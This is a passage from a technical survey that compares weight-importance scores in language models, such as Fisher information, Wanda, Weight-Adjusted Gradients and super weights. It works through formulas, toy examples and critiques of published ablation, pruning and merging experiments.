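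The choice of tokens matters because most tokens in a story have little to do with its question. For their theory-of-mind stories, Wu and colleagues used the loss on only the final token, which holds the answer. For C4, a large collection of web text, they used the loss on all tokens. Averaging the loss over 2,000 tokens before squaring the slope gives smaller scores than using a single token, just as it does with batches. This difference in scale doesn't affect the ranking within one set of scores, but it does affect comparisons of raw scores between the two sets.

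There is little theory to guide the choice of what share of the weights to select. Wu and colleagues tried shares up to 0.005% in steps of 0.0002%, 25 masks in all, and reported the one that lowered theory-of-mind accuracy most. The lowest accuracy among 25 masks tends to be lower than a typical result, even if the masks differ only by chance. A fair random control would therefore also need 25 attempts, with the most damaging one reported.

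Taking the top scores gives the mask with the largest total score for its size. It would also be the most damaging mask if the damage were simply the sum of the scores, that is, if weights did not interact. In support of this, Wu and colleagues sampled 100 weights at random from the matrices of each layer and found that the diagonal entries were orders of magnitude larger than the entries for pairs. But a mask is not a random sample. For a single token, the slope for the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ of a matrix is

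$$g_{ij} = \delta_i\,x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the input that the weight multiplies and $\delta_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output that the weight feeds. All weights in a row share $\delta_i$ and all weights in a column share $x_j$, so high scores cluster where sensitive outputs meet large inputs. Among 100 random weights in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, only about 2 of the 4,950 pairs share a row or a column. In a mask of top-ranked weights, far more pairs are likely to, and these are the pairs most likely to interact.

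### Ranking by matrix or over the whole model

Wu and colleagues rank the weights of each matrix separately, so every matrix contributes in proportion to its size. When 0.003% of the weights in Llama-3-8B are selected, a query matrix contributes about 500, a key matrix 126 and a down matrix 1,760. The three MLP matrices hold 81% of a layer's weights and therefore of its mask, whether or not they matter most. As a result, one cannot tell from the mask which matrices hold the most sensitive weights. The mask also includes the highest-scoring weights of an unimportant matrix and leaves out many critical weights from a matrix that has more of them than its quota allows.

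Ranking all of a model's weights together sets no quota for each layer, so the selected weights can be concentrated in one part of the model. In *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) ranked weights this way with their own score and selected about 24,000 in Google's Gemma3-12B, or two per million. Up to 6,665 of them came from a single late layer with 224 million weights, whereas an equal share would have been about 450. The average score, however, was highest in the early and middle layers. Hwang and colleagues take a middle course by ranking weights within each layer.

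A single ranking of all weights makes sense only if scores from different matrices are comparable. Matrices differ in the size of their inputs and their distance from the output, and both affect the slope. Ranking each matrix separately removes the effect of any factor that applies to the whole matrix, which is the best argument for doing so.

Both kinds of ranking select only from the candidate weights. Wu and colleagues considered only the large attention and MLP matrices, as did Datta and colleagues, so their procedures would have missed the single normalisation weight that Zhang and colleagues changed to ruin LLaMA-2-13B.

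### What it costs in memory

Scoring requires storing a running total for each weight in addition to the model. For 8 billion weights, the model takes 16 GB at two bytes per weight, the slopes from one backward pass take another 16 GB, and the running totals take 32 GB at four bytes each. That makes 64 GB, not counting the intermediate values that a backward pass also needs. A program can save most of the 16 GB for slopes by adding each matrix's squared slopes to the totals as soon as it computes them, then discarding the slopes.

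The totals need the extra precision because squaring makes small numbers much smaller. Wu and colleagues loaded their models in float16, a two-byte format whose smallest positive value is about $6\times10^{-8}$. A slope of 0.0001 has a square of $10^{-8}$, which float16 rounds to zero. If the totals were also in float16, many weights would score exactly zero. The order of the top weights might not change, but a ratio of two such scores would be meaningless.

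The finished mask of about 210,000 selected weights takes up less than 2 MB if the program stores only their positions. Computing a mask once also takes fewer resources than updating scores during training. Hwang and colleagues criticise an earlier fine-tuning method, SPIDER, for the memory it needs to keep a gradient history for every weight.

### Rival scores

The scores in the table combine the same few quantities in different ways. $w_{ij}$ is a weight, $g_{n,ij}$ is the slope of the loss on text $n$, $\bar g_{ij}$ is the average slope over all texts, and $\lVert x_j\rVert$ is the square root of the summed squares of the weight's inputs.

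| Score | Formula | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | $\lvert w_{ij}\rvert$ | small weights with large inputs |
| Gradient | $\lvert \bar g_{ij}\rvert$ | weights whose slopes cancel between texts; the size of the weight |
| Weight times gradient (SNIP) | $\lvert w_{ij}\,\bar g_{ij}\rvert$ | weights whose slopes cancel; damage that appears only after a large change |
| Fisher (empirical) | $\frac1N\sum_n g_{n,ij}^2$ | the size of the weight; whether its slopes agree between texts |
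| Weight times input norm (Wanda) | $\lvert w_{ij}\rvert\,\lVert x_j\rVert$ | whether later layers use the output |
| Weight-Adjusted Gradients | $-w_{ij}\,\bar g_{ij}$ | the same as weight times gradient |

Magnitude needs no data, so it gives the same mask for every task. Wanda needs only a forward pass and one number per input channel, or 4,096 numbers for a query matrix with 16.8 million weights. It ignores $\delta_i$, so a large input raises the scores of a whole column, even for outputs that have no effect on the prediction. Hwang and colleagues therefore consider such scores unreliable in models with massive activations, which are internal values far larger than their neighbours. *Wanda++*, by Yang, Zhen and colleagues, adds gradients computed within one transformer layer at a time, which supply some of the missing information without a backward pass through the entire model.

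Hwang and colleagues multiply all three ingredients:

$$S_{ij} = \lVert J_i\rVert\,\lvert w_{ij}\rvert\,\lvert x_j\rvert$$

Here $J_i$ holds the slopes of all the network's outputs with respect to the value that the weight feeds. Computing it exactly would take one backward pass per output, so the method instead adds the outputs with random plus and minus signs and takes the slope of the sum. The square of that slope equals $\lVert J_i\rVert^2$ on average. The square of the whole score resembles the estimated effect of deleting the weight, $\tfrac12F_{ii}w_i^2$, except that it counts every output equally rather than according to the model's probabilities.

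The absolute value of a Weight-Adjusted Gradient is the same product that SNIP, a pruning method from 2018, already used. SNIP also divides each score by the sum of all scores, which leaves their order unchanged. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that the product appears in earlier pruning work, but say that earlier authors treated it as a means to pruning and did not study it in its own right.

The Weight-Adjusted Gradient, $-w_i\bar g_i$, is a signed score. Setting a weight to zero changes it by $-w_i$, so the score equals a linear estimate of the resulting change in loss. Removing the weights with the highest scores should therefore raise the loss, and removing those with the lowest (most negative) scores should lower it. But when Datta and colleagues zeroed tiny sets from either end, performance collapsed in both cases, so the linear estimate seems to have the wrong sign for the lowest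 scores.

The score measures how sensitive the loss is to a proportional change in a weight, because the slope of the loss with respect to $u_i=\log\lvert w_i\rvert$ is $w_ig_i$. Multiplying weight $i$ by $1+\epsilon$ therefore changes the loss by about $\epsilon w_ig_i$. This approximation is accurate for an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, but zeroing a weight means $\epsilon=-1$, and the approximation isn't guaranteed to hold for changes that large. The score may well find fragile weights, but the mathematics does not explain why deleting them does so much damage.

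Some methods that choose weights for training favor small weights rather than large ones. *GaLLoP* (2025) combines this preference with a gradient criterion to keep fine-tuning from changing the important pretrained weights. A high score can therefore mean that a weight is dangerous to delete in one paper and that it is safe to change in another.

### How rescaling changes a Fisher score

The kind of rescaling that leaves a Llama MLP's behaviour unchanged but alters its Fisher values can also change which weights a mask selects. Suppose that a model contains two weights in a row, $a$ and $b$, and predicts one of two outcomes with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-abx})$. Only the product $ab$ affects the prediction. The Fisher information of each weight depends on the size of the other:

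$$F_a = p(1-p)\,b^2x^2, \qquad F_b = p(1-p)\,a^2x^2$$

With $a=b=x=1$, $F_a$ and $F_b$ are both 0.197. With $a=10$ and $b=0.1$, the model's prediction for each input is unchanged, but $F_a$ falls to 0.002 and $F_b$ rises to 19.7. A mask limited to one weight would then contain $b$. With $a=0.1$ and $b=10$, it would contain $a$.

Magnitude and gradient scores also change. When $a$ goes from 1 to 10, Wanda's score for $a$ rises tenfold, while its score for $b$ stays the same because $b$ is smaller but receives a proportionally larger input. Weight times gradient and the deletion cost both stay the same. Ranking weights within each matrix helps only if the whole matrix scales by the same factor, since rescaling a single neuron changes the order within the matrix.

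### First order local Influence

*Breach in the Shield* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that no such rescaling can change. It calls the score First order local Influence, or FI, an abbreviation easily confused with Fisher information. The paper itself expands FI once as "Fisher Information" and once as "Feature Importance".

The measure compares two effects of a small change to some weights. One is the change in $f=-\log p(\hat y\mid x)$, where $\hat y$ is the answer the model considers most likely. The other is the change in the whole set of predicted probabilities, for which the Fisher matrix supplies a distance. First order local Influence is the largest possible ratio of the squared change in $f$ to the squared distance:

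$$\mathrm{FI} = \nabla f^\top\,G^{-1}\,\nabla f$$

$G$ is the Fisher matrix of the chosen weights for the single input $x$, and $\nabla f$ lists the slopes of $f$. For a single weight, the formula reduces to the squared slope divided by the weight's Fisher information, $g_i^2/G_{ii}$. Dai and colleagues compute this ratio for every weight and average it over many inputs.

The division removes the effect of rescaling, but it also removes the size of the weight's influence. Take a model with two outcomes that gives its preferred one probability $q$, and let $a_i$ be the slope of the raw score with respect to weight $i$. Then $g_i^2=(1-q)^2a_i^2$ and $G_{ii}=q(1-q)a_i^2$, so

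$$\mathrm{FI}_i = \frac{1-q}{q}.$$

The score no longer depends on which weight it measures. If the model is 80% sure, every weight with any influence scores 0.25, so the measure cannot rank them. Averaging over inputs doesn't help, because these weights still tie on each input. Dai and colleagues suggest grouping tokens into two classes as one way to study toxic output, but the measure would not distinguish between weights in that setting.

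With three or more outcomes, scores can differ because a weight may move probability between outcomes other than the preferred one. Suppose that the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the answers A, B and C:

| | Slope for A | Slope for B | Slope for C | Fisher information | First order local Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Weight 2 | −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
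| Weight 3 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Weight 4 | 0.005 | −0.005 | −0.005 | 0.000025 | 1 |

Weight 4's slopes follow the same pattern as weight 1's but are a hundredth of the size. Its Fisher information is 10,000 times smaller, yet both weights score 1, the maximum $(1-q)/q$ for this input. The score measures how much of a weight's effect falls on the preferred answer, regardless of how strong that effect is.

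This makes it surprising that Dai and colleagues generally found that zeroing high-scoring weights did more damage than zeroing random low-scoring ones. The software may partly explain this result. A program needs a rule for weights whose Fisher information is almost zero, and if it gives them a score of zero, the scores regain some information about size. Weight times gradient is also unaffected by the rescaling described above, and it keeps the size of the effect.

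### Aiming a mask at one task

A mask computed on one task also contains weights that the model needs for everything else. When Wu and colleagues perturbed their theory-of-mind mask as it stood, accuracy on the task fell but perplexity also rose considerably. They therefore computed another mask $m'$ on C4 with the same budget and removed its weights from the task mask $m$:

$$m''_i = m_i\,(1-m'_i)$$

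The resulting mask contains the weights that rank in the top $\kappa$ for the task but not for general text. It usually contains fewer weights than the budget allows, and it is empty if the task and general-text masks select the same weights.

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, use a ratio instead. They wanted to make image classifiers forget some of their training images. Zeroing every weight with a non-zero Fisher score on those images would ruin the classifier, because most of these weights matter for other images too. Selective Synaptic Dampening selects weight $i$ only if

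$$F_i^{\text{forget}} > \alpha\,F_i^{\text{all}}$$

and then multiplies it by $\beta_i = \min(\lambda F_i^{\text{all}}/F_i^{\text{forget}},\,1)$. The more a weight specialises in the images to forget, the closer it moves to zero. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* gives the two constants the opposite letters, so the threshold is $\lambda$ there.

Ten weights are enough to show how subtraction and ratios differ. Let the scores be Fisher values on a task and on general text:

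| Weight | Task score | General score | Ratio | Task rank | General rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 70 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 1.2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 40 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 20 | 30 | 0.7 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 12 | 1 | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| 7 | 8 | 40 | 0.2 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 8 | 6 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 | 9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 10 | 8 |

With a budget of four, the task mask contains weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the general mask contains 1, 3, 5 and 7. Subtracting the general mask from the task mask leaves weights 2 and 4. Raising the budget to five adds weight 5 to the task mask, but it also adds weight 2 to the general mask, so only weight 4 remains. A larger budget can thus produce a smaller mask, because subtraction uses a sharp cut-off. A weight just below it on general text gets no protection, however important it is. Setting the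 general budget higher than the task budget would protect more of these weights.

A ratio threshold of 5 selects weights 2, 4, 6 and 9. With $\lambda=1$, dampening multiplies weight 2 by 0.14 and weight 9 by 0.04, so weight 9 shrinks most although it has almost no influence on the task. Selecting the two highest ratios would give weights 6 and 9, neither of which is among the two that subtraction selected from the same scores. Like first-order local influence, the ratio does not change under rescaling, because the numerator and denominator are multiplied by the same factor. For the same reason, it does not show the size of the effect. Also requiring a task score of at least 10 would remove weight 9 and keep 2, 4 and 6, but the fixed minimum would make the mask depend on scale again.

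Ratios also depend on how the two sets of scores were computed. If the general scores were all twice as large, perhaps because of a different choice of tokens in the loss, every ratio would halve and only weights 6 and 9 would exceed 5. The subtracted masks would stay the same, since doubling all the general scores doesn't change their ranks. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) describes a later variant of Selective Synaptic Dampening that divides each ratio by the largest one in its layer, which cancels any common factor. But the weight with the largest ratio in each layer then always scores 1, even if no weight in that layer specialises in the images to forget.

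The denominator in Selective Synaptic Dampening covers all the training data, including the images to forget. Foster and colleagues included these images so that they could compute the scores once, discard the data and reuse the scores for later requests. They expected little difference from using only the images to keep, because the images to forget are usually a small share of the total. But including them also caps the ratio. If they make up 5% of the data, a weight's average score over all the data is at least 5% of its average score over the images to forget, so no ratio can exceed 20 and a threshold of 20 would select no weights.

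## Disturbing the highest-scoring weights

The simplest test of a score is to disturb growing shares of the weights it ranks highest and check whether the model deteriorates faster than when the same number of randomly chosen weights is disturbed. The ranking is more useful when the scores vary widely. If all weights scored about the same, the top 1% would hardly differ from any other 1%.

### How unevenly the scores are spread

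Scores are extremely uneven within a model, with a tiny minority of weights scoring far above the rest. Sharma and colleagues computed the empirical Fisher for three older language models and found that only 0.001% of the weights in BERT, 0.02% in GPT-2 and 0.0009% in T5 scored 0.01 or more. Raw scores depend on scale, so these figures don't show that GPT-2 has more sensitive weights than BERT.

Cherilyn and Safaai (2026), in *Supernodes and Halos*, scored whole MLP neurons instead of single weights. (They call each neuron a channel, but it is not a channel of the residual stream.) Their score, the loss proxy, is

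$$\mathrm{LP}_i = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(u_i s_i)^2\big],$$

where $u_i$ is the neuron's value on a token and $s_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to that value. Zeroing a neuron changes its value by $-u_i$, so the loss proxy is the neuron's counterpart of the deletion cost, computed with the real next tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 1% of neurons in a layer, or about 143 of 14,336, held a median of 58.7% of that layer's total score. The share ranged from 33.0% to 86.1% and was highest in the first and last few layers. The median for Mistral-7B was 59.1%.

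This concentration develops during training. In OLMo-2-7B, a model whose developers published intermediate versions, the top 1% of weights accounted for 18.6% of the score after about a billion tokens of training and 71.7% after about 4 trillion.

Squaring accounts for much of the concentration. Suppose that one neuron in a hundred has a product $u_is_i$ of 10 and the other 99 have a product of 1. The first neuron accounts for 9% of the sum of the products, but 50% of the sum of their squares. Under a separate protocol for comparing model sizes, the top 1% of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B held 40.2% of the squared score, but only 4.9% when Cherilyn and Safaai averaged the absolute product without squaring it. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 61.4% and 5.8%. The claim that 1% of neurons carry most of a layer's importance is therefore justified only if damage grows with the square, as the quadratic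 approximation assumes.

Scores were similarly concentrated whether they were computed on encyclopedia text, web text, code or scientific papers, but the top neurons were mostly different. When the lists for two kinds of text were compared, on average about 6% of the neurons that appeared on at least one list appeared on both. For lists of 143 neurons, that means about 16 in common, compared with one or two by chance.

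### The loss surface of BERT

The BERT study, from 2024, was an early attempt to show what happens when high-scoring weights change. Sharma and colleagues moved the trained weights $w$ along two random directions, $\delta$ and $\eta$, and plotted the loss $L(w+\alpha\delta+\beta\eta)$ as a surface over $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A narrow valley in this surface means that small changes to the weights raise the loss quickly. The valley was narrow when the directions changed only the half of the weights with the highest Fisher scores. When they changed only the lowest-scoring half, the valley was about as wide as when they changed every weight.

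The researchers then narrowed the selection from the top 80% of weights to the top 0.25%. The surface became more deformed at first, but below 40% it stayed much the same. They concluded that perturbing 220,000 weights has as large an effect as perturbing 44 million.

The counts and percentages in this claim are inconsistent. The paper gives the model's size as 160 million and equates 220,000 weights with 0.25% of the model and 44 million with 40%. But 0.25% of 160 million is 400,000, and 40% is 64 million. Forty-four million is 40% of 110 million, the usual figure for this version of BERT, but 0.25% of 110 million is 275,000, not 220,000. On any of these counts, the larger set has more than a hundred times as many weights as the smaller one.

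The comparison itself has a more serious problem. If every weight takes an independent random step $d_i$ with a mean of zero, the quadratic approximation predicts an average rise in loss of

$$\tfrac12\sum_i F_{ii}\,\mathbb{E}[d_i^2].$$

No term in this sum is negative, so changing all the weights should raise the loss at least as much as changing only the top half by steps of the same size. The published surfaces show the opposite. This may be because the plotting method rescales each random direction to match the size of the model's weights. If it does this after the weights are selected, the weights in a small set move further than those in a large set, which would help to explain why changing 0.25% of the weights did as much damage as changing 40%. The paper does not say whether the rescaling came before or after the selection.

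The random control disturbed 80%, 60% and 40% of the weights, and the loss surface did not consistently get worse. The most striking claim, which concerns only 0.25% of the weights, therefore has no random control of matching size. The study also measured only the loss, so it does not show whether the damaged model could still do any task.

### Zeroing one to fifteen percent

Dai and colleagues measured task performance directly. They computed First order local Influence, which divides a weight's squared slope by its Fisher information, for every entry in the weight matrices of Qwen2-7B. For calibration data, they used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge, and they computed the score from only the probabilities of the answers A, B, C and D.

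On the geography questions, zeroing the top 1% of weights (about 70 million) lowered accuracy to below the 25% expected from guessing. Zeroing a random 5% made little difference. (The model is listed as Qwen2.5 in one caption of the published version, but as Qwen2 in the appendix and the preprint.) Across business, geography, culture and law, zeroing the top 2–3% lowered performance by up to 75%.

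A damaged model that always picks the same letter can score below 25%, because that letter may be the correct answer to fewer than a quarter of the questions. Accuracy below 25% therefore need not mean that the model prefers wrong answers.

The weights in the random control were also drawn from those with lower scores, according to the preprint by Dai and colleagues. A truly random 5% of this model's weights would include about 3.5 million of the top-scoring 1%. If a few of those were critical, the random curve would have fallen sooner.

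To test generated text, Dai and colleagues used AlpacaEval, a set of instructions on which an automatic judge compares a model's responses with those of a reference model, here GPT-3.5 Turbo. They rescored the weights using the first five tokens of sampled responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won, corrected for response length. The first number in each pair is the result of zeroing the top-scoring weights, and the second is the result for the random control.

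| Model | Intact | 6% zeroed | 8% zeroed | 10% zeroed | 12% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 43 | 38 / 41 | 29 / 34 | 9 / 42 | 1 / 8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 42 | 40 / 38 | 12 / 30 | 0 / 12 | 0 / 1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 42 | 32 / 40 | 12 / 35 | 0 / 19 | 0 / 10 |
| Qwen2-7B | 41 | 3 / 35 | 2 / 25 | 3 / 20 | 3 / 8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 14 | 3 / 7 | 4 / 2 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 2 |

Zeroing the top-scoring weights did more damage than zeroing random ones in 18 of the 20 comparisons, but in most of the models the difference was large only over a narrow range of zeroing fractions. At 6%, the three Llama models had lost at most a quarter of their win rate, while Qwen2-7B had already collapsed. At 12%, even random zeroing ruined every model.

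The results for zeroing random weights in Llama-2-13B are implausible. The model won 34% of comparisons with 8% of its weights zeroed and 42% with 10% zeroed, then only 8% with 12% zeroed. A second measure, word overlap with the intact model's responses, rose from 0.43 to 0.68 between 8% and 10%, although the reported spreads are only 0.06 and 0.01. Either there were too few draws to show the real variation, or one of the entries is wrong. The largest gap in the table, 9% against 42%, depends on the 42% figure.

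Results were similar for LLaVA-1.5-13B, a model that answers questions about images. When 5% of the weights were zeroed, accuracy on four kinds of question was 78–89% if they were the top-scoring weights and 81–90% if they were chosen at random. When 15% were zeroed, accuracy was 25–40% and 61–71%, respectively.

These shares are large for a method meant to find critical weights. When Zhang and colleagues zeroed the top 3% of each matrix in LLaMA-2-7B, ranked by a different score, the model predicted Arabic text worse than uniform guessing. When twice that share was zeroed by First order local Influence, the model still won 32% of its comparisons, down from 42%. This contrast is what one would expect if First order local Influence ignores how strong a weight's influence is, but it is only suggestive because the two tests differ in language and in what they measure.

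### Zeroing a few weights per million

Datta and colleagues found collapses after zeroing far smaller shares of the weights, which they chose using their Weight-Adjusted Gradient. This score is the weight times its gradient, with the sign reversed. They tested Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B on two sets of programming problems, a set of school mathematics problems and a test of everyday reasoning. On each task, they zeroed up to two weights per million, choosing those with the lowest scores, the highest scores or the largest absolute scores. They repeated this using the gradient alone and the weight's value alone as scores.

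Zeroing about 1,500 of the highest-scoring weights, or 0.5 per million, reduced Llama-3.2-3B's performance to almost zero on most of the tasks. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by gradient or value alone did not consistently cause a collapse. This is good evidence that the product of gradient and value captures something that neither does alone, because the comparison sets were the same size and also contained weights that looked important by some measure.

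The damaged models that scored zero failed in different ways. With 4,000 weights zeroed, Qwen3-4B failed to write a short function. Depending on the set of weights, it produced empty documentation, repeated the function's first lines or looped on one sentence. With 8,000 zeroed, it was asked to split \$20 equally among Greg and his three siblings. After losing the weights with the largest absolute scores, it repeated "Greg" endlessly. After losing those with the lowest scores, it wrote fluently but divided by three instead of four. It answered both questions correctly after losing any of the six sets chosen by gradient or value alone.

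These tasks require the model to generate an entire answer, so a model that starts looping scores zero even if it still has the skill being tested. The sudden fall in the curves therefore shows where generation breaks down, which may happen long before the model loses that skill. The results are also hard to compare with the multiple-choice results for Qwen2-7B, where a broken model still scores near 25%.

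The curves include no random sets of weights and no sets chosen by Fisher information. Random sets of this size would probably have had no effect, since even the weights with the largest values or gradients often had little. The missing Fisher comparison matters more, because Fisher information might have led to many of the same weights. When a weight's gradient is similar across examples, the square of its Weight-Adjusted Gradient resembles the Fisher estimate of how much deleting the weight would raise the loss.

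It is also unclear how far the results carry over to new examples. Datta and colleagues computed the gradients on each task's evaluation set and report measuring performance on a held-out evaluation set, but they don't say whether the two sets shared any examples.

### Removing whole neurons

Cherilyn and Safaai tested their neuron score by removing half of the MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B without any retraining. The intact model has a perplexity of 6.2 on Wikipedia text. They always removed the same number of neurons, but the rankings differed in how many of the top 1% by loss proxy they removed:

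| How they chose the neurons to remove | Share of the top 1% removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss proxy, top 1% protected | 0% | 55.8 |
| Smallest activations | 19.6% | 65.5 |
| RIA, a pruning score | 15.5% | 109.7 |
| Wanda | 24.3% | 989 |
| Smallest weights | 41.7% | 9,790 |
| At random | about 50% expected | 17,429 |
| Top 1% first | 100% | 811,894 |

Removing the lowest-scoring neurons raised the loss by 2.2, removing neurons at random raised it by 7.9, and removing the top 1% first raised it by 11.8. Further runs with random masks always removed half of the neurons but varied how many of the top neurons were among them. Perplexity rose with the number of top neurons removed, so the total number removed does not explain the collapse.

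Wanda does badly here partly because it scores single weights. Cherilyn and Safaai adapted it by adding up the scores of all the weights in each neuron. When Wanda instead removed half of the individual MLP weights, as its designers intended, perplexity rose only to 9.3.

The share of top neurons removed also predicts damage only roughly. Removing the neurons with the smallest activations took out 897 of the 4,576 top neurons and did almost as little harm as taking out none. RIA took out only 710 and did more harm. So either some top neurons must matter much more than others, or the choice among the remaining neurons must matter too.

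Explicitly protecting the top 1% of neurons contributed nothing at this level, because their ranking alone kept them out of the half to be removed. In another control, Cherilyn and Safaai protected random neurons instead and still removed those with the lowest loss proxy, and perplexity was 55.9.

It is also doubtful that there is one fixed set of indispensable neurons. In a variant of the method, calibrating on C4 web text gave a perplexity of 40.3 on Wikipedia text, while calibrating on the same amount of Wikipedia text gave 48.4. The two sources tend to produce very different lists of top neurons. C4 gave the better result although it matches the test text less closely, which fits poorly with the paper's advice to calibrate on text that resembles the intended use.

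Replacing the top neurons' values with their averages was also very damaging, while doing the same to random neurons had a negligible effect. If the top neurons only supplied a constant, the average would have been an adequate substitute, so the model must depend on how their values change from token to token.

The "halos" of the title are neurons connected to this core. Cherilyn and Safaai found the 256 residual-stream channels that a layer's top neurons write to most strongly, then the neurons in the next layer that read most heavily from those channels. Blocking the channels changed the values of these reader neurons 1.9 times as much as it changed the values of random neurons. Protecting the strongest readers from pruning helped mainly when pruning was heavy. It lowered perplexity from 629 to 423 with 70% of neurons removed, but with 50% removed it helped in one series of runs and made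 almost no difference in another.

### Protecting the highest-scoring weights

If high-scoring weights are fragile, protecting them should limit the damage when the other weights change. Dai and colleagues tried this with model merging, which combines the weights of two models to get the skills of both. They merged Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 61.6% on mathematics questions, with HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model that scored 72.4% on health questions. Both derive from the same base model. When a weight ranked in the top few percent of only one model, the merged model kept that model's value.

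With simple averaging of the weights, protection raised mean accuracy on the two subjects from 52.4% to 53.3%. With task arithmetic, which adds both models' changes to the base model, protection made no real difference (58.7% without it and 58.6% with it). The best result came from TIES, which first discards some of each model's changes and then resolves conflicts between the rest. Protecting weights in the first step raised accuracy from 58.1% to 59.5%, while protecting them in the second step raised it only to 58.4%.

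Gains of about one point are weak evidence for the score. Dai and colleagues used validation data to choose what share of the weights to protect, between 1% and 10%, so the protected versions had an extra setting to tune. They report no repeated runs and did not compare their results with protecting a random set of the same size. Keeping any weights from a single model might help a little, because averaging changes every weight on which the two models differ.

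Datta and colleagues did include a random control when they protected weights from quantisation, which rounds weights to save memory. They kept 5% or 10% of the groups of weights in each matrix at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4 bits. The table shows the percentage of programming problems solved, averaged over two benchmarks and both shares:

| How they chose the protected groups | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma3-12B |
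|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.2 | 52.3 |
| Magnitude | 29.7 | 52.7 |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon score | 34.8 | 52.4 |
| Weight-Adjusted Gradients | 35.2 | 53.3 |
| The last two combined | 36.1 | 53.6 |

In the smaller model, both the Optimal Brain Surgeon score and the Weight-Adjusted Gradient beat random choice by more than five points. Their results differ by less than the standard error in both models. In Gemma3-12B, all the methods are within 1.3 points of each other. Rounding is a much smaller change than zeroing, and a few weights per million make up a negligible part of the protected groups, so success here depends on the ranking of both ordinary and extreme weights.

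### How well the scores predict damage

A score can pick out a damaging set of weights without predicting how much damage each one will do. The clearest evidence of this is for the loss proxy, because Cherilyn and Safaai also removed neurons one at a time. Removing neurons with very high scores caused more damage on average, and the score found damaging neurons more often than activation size did. But the effects of single removals were so sparse and noisy that the researchers did not consider the correlation over all neurons an informative test. The loss proxy is therefore useful for finding candidates among the highest-scoring neurons, but it gives little information about the order of the rest.

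First order local Influence usually beats random choice, but Dai and colleagues did not compare it with other scores for choosing weights to zero. They did compare it with other scores for choosing which 0.1% of the dimensions of the token vectors to perturb. Average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on four MMLU subjects fell from 82.3% to 81.8% for random dimensions, to 73.7% for those with the highest First order local Influence, and to between 74.5% and 74.6% for those chosen with three other gradient-based scores. Any of the gradient-based scores therefore gave nearly all of the advantage over random choice.

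The Weight-Adjusted Gradient finds the smallest damaging sets of weights, but its sign does not predict whether zeroing them helps or harms. Of these experiments, only the BERT study directly tests plain Fisher information. Its step sizes are uncertain, and it has no control for the smallest set.

Another limitation of all the curves for weights is that they show only the effect of zeroing whole sets. If zeroing 1,500 weights ruins Llama-3.2-3B, several hundred of them may each contribute some of the damage, or one may account for nearly all of it. The curve would look the same in both cases once that one weight was in the set. Telling the cases apart requires zeroing the selected weights one at a time, or restoring the most damaging one and checking whether the model recovers.

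## Single weights and units that can break a model

Changing one weight is enough to make some models collapse. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* describes an early example, a normalisation weight in LLaMA-2-13B. The researchers fine-tuned the model on six languages and picked out the weights that changed least, reasoning that these hold what all languages share. These weights clustered in certain rows and columns of the matrices. They then perturbed single channels of the residual stream across all layers, and perturbing channel 2,100 or 4,743 did far more damage than perturbing the others they tried.

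Next they changed one normalisation weight at a time, each from the weights that scale the input to a layer's attention. The intact model had a perplexity of 5.865. Layers are numbered from 0 here and below.

| Weight changed | Reset to 1 | Multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 2,100, layer 0 | 5.866 | 5.866 |
| Channel 2,100, layer 1 | 83,224 | 4,363 |
| Channel 2,800, layer 1 | 5.860 | 5.859 |
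| Channel 4,200, layer 1 | 5.858 | 5.864 |

Multiplying the critical weight by four gave a perplexity of 258, so the damage was smallest at four times, larger at ten times, and largest when the weight was reset to 1. This may be because the learned value was below 0.1, which would make the reset the largest of the three increases. The weight would then normally keep a channel with very large values from dominating the attention part of layer 1. This is a guess, because the paper reports neither the learned weight nor the channel's values. The control is also limited to two other channels, but the gap between 5.86 and 83,224 is so large that a better control is hardly necessary.

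### Finding a super weight in one forward pass

Yu and colleagues found single critical weights in the MLP's down matrix and a cheap way to locate them. The method needs one prompt, no gradients and no calibration data. Each output of the down matrix is a sum over all the neurons in the layer:

$$y_j = \sum_k W_{jk}\,x_k$$

If one input $x_k$ and the weight $W_{jk}$ that multiplies it are both far larger than the rest, their product dominates the sum, so $y_j \approx W_{jk}x_k$. The researchers run the prompt through the model and record the largest input and the largest output of every down matrix. In layer 2 of Llama-7B, the input jumps at neuron 7,003 and the output at channel 3,968, so the super weight is in row 3,968 and column 7,003. (One caption in the paper swaps the row and the column, but its code example uses this order.) The researchers then zero that weight and repeat the search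 until no large jumps remain.

An example with round numbers shows why both factors must be large. Suppose a typical input is 0.1 and a typical weight is 0.02. One input is 200 times the typical size, and one weight is 50 times the typical size. The table gives the product for each combination.

| | Ordinary weight (0.02) | Large weight (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input (0.1) | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| Large input (20) | 0.4 | 20 |

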